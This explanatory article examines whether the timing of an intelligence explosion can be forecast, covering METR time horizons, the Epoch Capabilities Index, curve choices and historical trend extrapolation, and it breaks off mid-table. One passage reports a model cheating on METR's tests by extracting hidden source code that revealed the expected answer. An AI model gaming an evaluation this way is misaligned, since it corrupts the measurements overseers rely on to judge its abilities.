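# Can the timing of an intelligence explosion be forecast? Trend extrapolation, bottleneck arguments and uncertainty

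## What would a forecast of an intelligence explosion have to predict?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI systems doing AI research, in which years of progress happen in months or less. Forecasters disagree by years about when one might happen, partly because they are predicting the dates of different events.

### From Good's machine to automated research

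The statistician Irving John Good named the intelligence explosion in the 1960s. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to *Good 1964*, a flyingpenguin blog post on its origins. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defines this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

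That last step depends on the premise that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this the proportionality thesis, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it along with some thirty other formulations. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, a cleverer designer may still make slower progress, and the explosion does not follow.

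*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version, in which no single machine has to outthink everybody. AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, and because a developer can run many copies of a system at once, the developer's research workforce grows. That workforce then produces systems that are more capable or cheaper to run, which enlarges the workforce again.

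OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide the first number by the second to estimate that this computing power could match the daily output of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a system with expert-level ability would cost no more to run than today's systems do. It also doesn't account for how well the researchers could work together, and millions of them might duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips.

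### What goes into AI progress

Research labour is one input among several. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat a model's capabilities as the product of training computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half the computing power is twice as efficient. One simple measure of progress is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

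Those better algorithms come from human or automated researchers, who need computing power to test their ideas. Automated researchers also need it to run. A developer with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to divide it between training the next model, testing ideas for it, and running the AI systems that propose and carry out the tests.

AI could also speed up progress by improving chips, but new hardware requires factories and data centres that take years to build. Software improvements can feed back into research almost immediately, so Chan and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by software alone.

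### Three questions behind one date

A date for "the intelligence explosion" usually answers, or seems to answer, three questions together:

- When will AI research be fully automated, so that AI systems can do all the work of developing better AI without human researchers?
- Will progress then accelerate by itself?
- How fast will it go, and how far?

Good's argument goes directly from the first of these to the last, but Cunningham and colleagues treat them separately. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Even then, companies may keep employing people because new practices spread slowly or regulators require it. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Automating research does not guarantee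 such acceleration, because discoveries may get harder to find or research may run short of something AI cannot supply.

Suppose a forecaster writes in 2026 that AI systems will take over all AI research in 2029 and that superintelligence will follow within a year. The systems do take over in 2029, but the easy discoveries are gone, and even with an enormous automated workforce, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about as long as the last. The forecaster was right about the date of automation but wrong about the explosion. A colleague who expected automation in 2035, six years too late, correctly predicted that it would not accelerate progress.

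SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that logs such predictions, quotes Good as thinking it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing, but it is no evidence about whether such a machine would set off an explosion, since that can't be tested until one exists.

The events also don't have to arrive in a fixed order. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone can see an acceleration, and rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. A forecaster who watches only the speed of progress could therefore miss the start of self-amplification, or announce it when progress is rapid for another reason, such as a burst of spending on chips.

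Estimates of an intelligence explosion's speed and extent also vary. In simulations with the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the passage from full automation to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until more computing power is available. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, therefore gave this stage its own probabilities, with a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding and a 60% chance within three years.

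Capability could grow faster than exponentially with or without reaching infinity at a definite date. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on (12 divided by the number of the doubling), growth is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recent modelling has neglected this second kind of growth, and that growth towards infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than economists' models suggest. Such growth would require the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero.

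Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which no physical system does. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of progress made in months or less, which could happen and which a forecaster could date.

### The milestones

To make forecasts checkable, the AI Futures Project dates the arrival of systems with particular abilities. Its terms recur throughout the debate.

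| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding work of a leading AI project, in place of its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, including the choice of what to try, with the judgement of the best human researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, and so all desk work, at least as well as top human experts |
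| Artificial superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The superhuman AI researcher differs from the automated coder in having research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. An automated coder lets a project run its experiments faster, but people may still need to choose which ones to run. The superhuman AI researcher corresponds to full automation of AI research, but it need not be skilled in law or medicine. The AI Futures Project therefore dates top-expert-dominating AI separately, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for that milestone.

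The definitions change between versions. In April 2025, a superhuman AI researcher had to do the job of the best human researcher faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By December, according to the wording Cunningham collected, it had to do the job 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents. The project has also defined the automated coder milestone as the point when the leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools, which could happen while the engineers were still useful.

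Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher whom Cunningham also quotes, uses a scale that shows how much such tests can differ. At *adequacy*, a field can barely keep going without humans. At *parity*, removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing all the people. At *supremacy*, productivity would rise if the people left. "AI can do AI research without humans" is true at all three levels, but the first and last may be years apart. If a forecaster gives a date for automation without specifying the level, the forecast could be counted as correct under quite different outcomes.

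### What "recursive self-improvement" means

"Recursive self-improvement", the phrase most often used for all of this, is even less precise. In a note, two economists at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classify its current uses. Everyone uses it to mean some feedback in which models' capabilities help improve models. For some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback is enough. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

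*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Claude developer Anthropic, uses the term most strictly, to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. By that standard, the company wrote, "We are not there yet".

Recursive self-improvement has not begun under the strictest meaning of the term, but under the loosest it began when programmers first used a language model to write training code, and arguably long before, since better chips have always helped engineers design better chips. People who agree on every fact about an AI company can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started. Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic report, distinguished in the same month between a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

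The academic literature has the same problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the field's vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") doesn't distinguish between very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research. The economists at METR gave up the term for technical purposes and instead ask how strong the feedback is. That question is more useful to a forecaster because its answer is a quantity that can change from year to year.

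### Uplift and the progress multiplier

Two measures of that feedback are easy to confuse. *Uplift* is how much more a researcher gets done with AI help than without it. The *progress multiplier* is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI help. The progress multiplier is usually smaller than uplift, often much smaller.

Suppose a team spends half of a ten-week project writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks, so research moves about 1.8 times as fast. Suppose also that half of each year's gain in capabilities comes from better algorithms and half from larger training runs, which AI help leaves unchanged. The capabilities that the forecaster wants to date then improve about 1.4 times as fast as they otherwise would.

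The gap is just as wide in practice. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, while its benchmark scores were rising at about twice their earlier rate. METR regarded the staff's answers as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into them, and individual gains do not amount to an acceleration of the whole company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Even the doubling is not quite a progress multiplier, because it compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with an Anthropic working without AI.

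### The condition that nobody slows down

Forecasters' dates usually depend on the assumption, stated or not, that nobody deliberately slows the work. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The condition is reasonable because trends in benchmark scores and models of research inputs provide information about the technical pace but very little about what governments and company boards will decide. Cunningham and colleagues similarly caution that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met.

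Readers could ignore the condition while no developer was holding back, but in 2026 individual developers paused some of their training. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. The call has not necessarily slowed development, though. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

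A conditional forecast can differ substantially from an unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by a certain year if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Anyone who mistakes the 60% for the overall probability overestimates it by a third.

The condition also makes forecasts harder to score. "Substantial" has no agreed threshold, so if the forecast date passed without the predicted event after a two-month pause, the forecaster could claim either that the pause voided the forecast or that it made no difference. The forecasts are also used to argue for slowing down. The AI Futures Project followed its November dates with the conclusion that, if they are right, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace frontier development. If developers took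 that advice, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody could tell from the outcome whether the forecast had been accurate.

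## How does extending a trend produce a date?

The simplest forecast assumes that nobody slows the work down and that AI keeps improving as it has so far. The forecaster chooses a measure of capability, fits a curve to the scores of past models, decides what score would amount to full automation of AI research, and reads off the date when the curve reaches that score. The choices of measure, curve and threshold can each move the date by months or years.

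### Measuring AI in human working time

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Models soon score close to full marks on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and scores on the harder tests that replace them can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes it impossible to draw a long trend line. To avoid this problem, METR rated every task, whichever test it came from, by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. On that scale, GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about 50 minutes in 2025.

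According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks it uses to test AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent (a model equipped with tools) then tries each task six times.

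For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the length of a task into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^b)

L is the length of the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, that probability is one half. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model should complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

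A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The model's success rate on tasks of that length is about 50% on average, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

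METR then plots the models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line. If the frontier horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D days, it reaches a threshold H* after

D × log₂(H* / H₀) days.

### Where the tasks run out

Fitting the logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves nearly every task, its horizon is clearly long but can't be estimated precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

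The suite behind this estimate, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated", and since May METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts.

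In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that were more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities still followed an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review article.

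### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can also get past the limits of one test by combining many. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The technique is item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the mathematics for a sister index built from maths questions. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

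σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the predicted results match the real ones as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both. The ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks.

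The size of a point is a convention. Epoch scaled its maths index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to make it comparable with the ECI. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best ECI score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, reports a rule of thumb for converting between the two measures: among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied this conversion to Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and estimated that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion allows estimates above METR's 16-hour ceiling, but forecasters derived it from models below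 the ceiling and have to assume that it still holds above.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to reading growth rates off any of these charts. He argues that measuring how fast something grows requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so the same models could seem to be speeding up on one measure and slowing down on another. A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by setting the threshold on the same scale as the data, so that only the date of crossing matters. But Lewis's objection still applies fully to the forecast's assumption that a line that was straight on that scale in the past will stay straight.

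### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three doubling times, which depend on how far back the fit goes:

- 196.5 days for models since 2019
- 130.8 days for models since 2023
- 88.6 days for models since 2024

Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. Newsroom America gives that figure for METR's plot as it stood before the November update, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly the same figure in June.

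The long record gives a forecaster more data, but some of it comes from years when companies built models differently. The short record reflects current methods but includes few models. Results in early 2026 fit the short record better. The longest horizon METR had then measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR researcher, notes that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and the researcher already felt that their month-old forecasts were "much too conservative".

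The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR moved to its new suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two sets of models mostly overlapped. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the estimate for the later GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian dropped that assumption, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's January table, the horizon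 rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the frontier crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. That makes any trend that includes those years look faster. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or one doubling about every 113 days. This is slower than one every 88.6 days and much faster than one every 196.5, but it is a rough figure because it rests on two models.

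### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose the frontier horizon was 16 hours on 1 April 2026, at the limit of what METR could measure reliably. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7.0 doublings away. The horizon would reach a working year in about 1.7 years if it doubled every 88.6 days, and in about 3.7 years if it doubled every 196.5 days.

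| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| About 4 months (later readings) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | January 2028 | December 2029 |

None of these is a date for full automation, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to it. The 2025 paper chose a month as its threshold and claimed only that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carried over to real software work. Many readers took this as a forecast of artificial general intelligence, which Second Thoughts calls a misreading. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, guesses that six-month horizons would let AI companies roughly double the speed of their internal research, which is well short of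 running it without people. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive, but that milestone isn't defined by a task length in hours. If the right threshold is ten times longer than the forecaster's, full automation would come 3.3 doublings later than forecast, which is ten months at the fastest rate in the table and 1.8 years at the slowest.

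Requiring a higher success rate also makes the date later. Few companies would hand over a year of research to a system that fails half the time. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that METR added to its tracker in May, had an 80% horizon of about four hours, according to Naam. Starting from four hours instead of 16 adds two doublings, so the 80% horizon reaches a working year in June 2028 at the fastest doubling rate and in January 2031 at the slowest.

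If b equals 1 in the logistic curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of it. A 50% horizon of 16 hours then corresponds to a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Reaching a working year at 99% reliability therefore takes 6.6 more doublings than at 50%. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation along the tail of the curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

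METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% have done so. In that case, requiring a higher success rate delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* thought they saw the two horizons diverge in early 2026, with the 80% horizon returning to its earlier, slower slope while the 50% horizon rose sharply. One suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures. If the 80% horizon does grow more slowly, the delay gets longer with every doubling.

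Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on the date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks really take. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, the whole trend line shifts upwards and its slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date in the example by about three and a half to eight months, whereas the choice between METR's fastest and slowest doubling times moves it by two years. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler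 could not test for this.

The starting point would also differ if the trend measured performance on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours in October 2026.

### Which curve?

All the dates so far assume a constant doubling time. Epoch AI tested that assumption in April 2026 by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the maths index, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

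| Curve | Formula | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | One constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One doubling time for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | The doubling time may change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Doublings get shorter, very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Doublings per year rise by the same amount each year |
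| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Doublings get shorter at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Doublings per year themselves grow exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at a definite date |

Epoch took the logarithm of the horizon before fitting the curves, so the straight line in the first row is an ordinary exponential trend, and the curve named "exponential" is far steeper.

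A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch scored the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For METR's horizon, it fitted all eight curves to models released up to January 2024 and checked their predictions against later models. Then it added the next model to the training data and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also left out individual data points to see whether the curves' ranking would change.

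Progress on three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best across those three. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and generate a long chain of working before they answer, scored higher from the start and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML a single line predicted best, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can therefore train models on these subjects by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results.

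This supports using a recent doubling time instead of the average since 2019, but it doesn't settle which curve to extend for years. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Curves that agree closely over six months can reach a working year at dates that are years apart.

The break could also reverse. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress was fast in 2024 and 2025 because companies rapidly increased the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, starting from a small share of the total. They can't keep multiplying that share once it is large, so the author expected the pace to fall back towards one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time in the example is 88.6 days until the end of 2026 and 196.5 days afterwards, the time horizon reaches a working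 year in January 2029, 13 months later than if the fast pace lasts.

### Does the horizon have to grow faster than exponentially?

*AI 2027* used a steeper curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. The argument for this curve is that skilled people can make headway on projects of almost any length, because they plan, notice mistakes and change course. An AI system that could match them at any length would have no finite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if AI matches people at some definite date, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then.

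Later doublings in task length may also be easier because they require fewer new skills. To progress from one-minute tasks to one-day tasks, a system has to learn to plan, find its own errors and keep track of what it has tried. A system that can already run a one-year project probably needs to learn little more to run a two-year one.

The dates come much earlier if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 16 hours with a first doubling of 88.6 days, the horizon reaches a working year in 1.3 years, instead of 1.7 with a constant doubling time, and becomes infinite after 2.4 years. With a first doubling of 196.5 days, it reaches a working year in 2.8 years instead of 3.7, and becomes infinite after 5.4.

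The first argument is valid, but it assumes that AI will match people on tasks of every length by some date, which is much of what the forecast was meant to establish. It also doesn't show where the bend begins. A horizon could double steadily until it reached ten working years, and start rising much faster only then, long after AI had taken over AI research. In that case the bend would not change the date of automation.

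The data give the steeper curve little support so far. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for models released between 2019 and March 2025. The argument from skills implies that additional length should add less and less difficulty as tasks get long. Fithian found this pattern for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but for longer tasks difficulty again rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The suite contains few tasks longer than a day, so it would not show a flattening at weeks or months.

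When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the LessWrong user tdo (2025) posted its 80% horizon, 25 minutes, in *tdko's Shortform*. Another user replied that this was strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which showed four hours at the end of that year, and couldn't see how any model would close the gap in time. No model did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only months behind the curve. That is 3.3 doublings in roughly eight months, faster than any of METR's fitted rates, although METR changed its tasks in between and two models are weak evidence of a trend. Such a burst fits both a steeper curve and a steady exponential with a short doubling time and some noise. To distinguish them, METR would need reliable human times for tasks that last weeks or months, and each attempt at such a task takes skilled people weeks or months of work.

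## How far can the trends be trusted?

A date extrapolated from a trend can be wrong if progress speeds up or slows down, or if the trend continues but measures something other than the ability to do AI research.

### How well other technologies kept to their trends

Forecasters have extended exponential trends for decades. The best known is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this approach works for technology in general. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they used only the six most recent years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the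 actual costs.

Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n,

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. The forecast adds μ for each year ahead. Someone who instead draws a straight line through all the data treats an unusually good year as a blip, after which costs will return to the line. In a random walk the gain is permanent, and progress continues from the new level at the old rate. The random walk predicted better, especially over short distances. Applied to AI, it would start the forecast from the latest model's score, even if that score lies well above the fitted line.

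Because the shocks accumulate, the errors grow with distance. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and the shocks have standard deviation K, the typical error τ years ahead is

K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The τ under the root comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimate of μ. When that estimate is based on five yearly changes, a ten-year forecast has five times the typical error of a one-year forecast.

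The real errors grew in this way but were larger, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs seemed to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Among the fastest, one year's random shock was roughly three-quarters as large as one year's average progress. At that ratio, a three-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically miss by about two years' worth of progress. If AI behaves like these technologies and a forecaster expects its time horizon to reach a working year in three years, the horizon after three years could instead be at the level forecast for year one or year five.

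Trends in the data sometimes changed suddenly, but the changes were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Expert opinion has done worse in at least one case, underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. But this comparison makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop.

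They also found that more history gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. This counts against extrapolating METR's trend from only the data since 2024. The argument for using only those data is Epoch AI's evidence that reasoning models started a new, steeper trend. If they did, the older data describe a process that has ended.

### A singularity due on 13 November 2026

A constant drift cannot produce an explosion. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois tried a curve that could. As Pielke (2026) recounts in *Doomsday Friday*, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them. Their result was close to

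population = 179 billion / years remaining until late 2026.

In von Foerster and his colleagues' model, the population doubles each time the number of years left before a certain date halves, and becomes infinite on that date. They estimated the date as 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and chose Friday 13 November 2026.

They explained this by a feedback loop. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population solves more of its problems and can grow faster. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, point out that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, with automated researchers in place of people.

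The population curve did well for about three decades. It implied 5.0 billion people in 1990, and the world had passed that number by 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the equation outperformed most experts, and population began to fall behind it only around 1993. The curve implied 26.6 billion people in 2020 and more than 200 billion on the final day. The United Nations estimates the 2026 population at about 8.3 billion.

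A forecaster who had watched the growth rate instead of the total would have noticed the problem much sooner. The curve implied that yearly growth would rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, but it peaked in the early 1960s, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", Cohen said of von Foerster. The total stayed near the curve for another 30 years because it takes a long time to show that the growth rate has stopped rising. For AI, the equivalent check on a steeper-than-exponential forecast is whether doubling times are still getting shorter, since a new model can land close to the predicted curve even after they have stopped shortening.

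Families began to have fewer children as incomes rose, schooling expanded and people moved to cities. The equation included none of this, and two thousand years of population totals showed no sign of it. The choice of curve also determined part of the answer in advance, because a hyperbola that fits accelerating data always reaches infinity at some date. The data could only determine which date.

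Even a forecaster who had the right trend could not predict the date exactly, because progress depends partly on chance. Li and colleagues model software progress as a series of randomly timed improvements, each of which makes the next arrive sooner on average. In that model, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the expected time remaining. If every improvement doubles the software's quality, the standard deviation is about 37% of the expected wait. That is four and a half months when the explosion is expected in a year, and three weeks when it is expected in two months. If every improvement adds 10%, the standard deviation is about 14% of the expected wait. A real forecaster would face more uncertainty than this, because both figures assume that the model's parameters are known exactly.

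The same model gives a rough idea of how long acceleration could go unnoticed. It assumes an observer who sees every improvement, knows the initial rate of improvements, and accepts a 5% risk of error. Under Li and colleagues' illustrative settings, if each improvement is 10%, the observer needs to see about 29 improvements to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. By then the software is 16 times as good as at the start. Real observers see only model releases and benchmark scores, so they would need longer.

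### Which way have AI forecasts missed?

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also relied on faster-than-exponential growth. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compared actual and predicted progress on each measure and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions, such as coding agents that were impressive but unreliable, were on schedule.

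The table lists some of these predictions alongside two other forecasts. One comes from a survey about AI in 2025, and the other extends METR's trend since 2019, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon. SWE-bench Verified, which appears twice, tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
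| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
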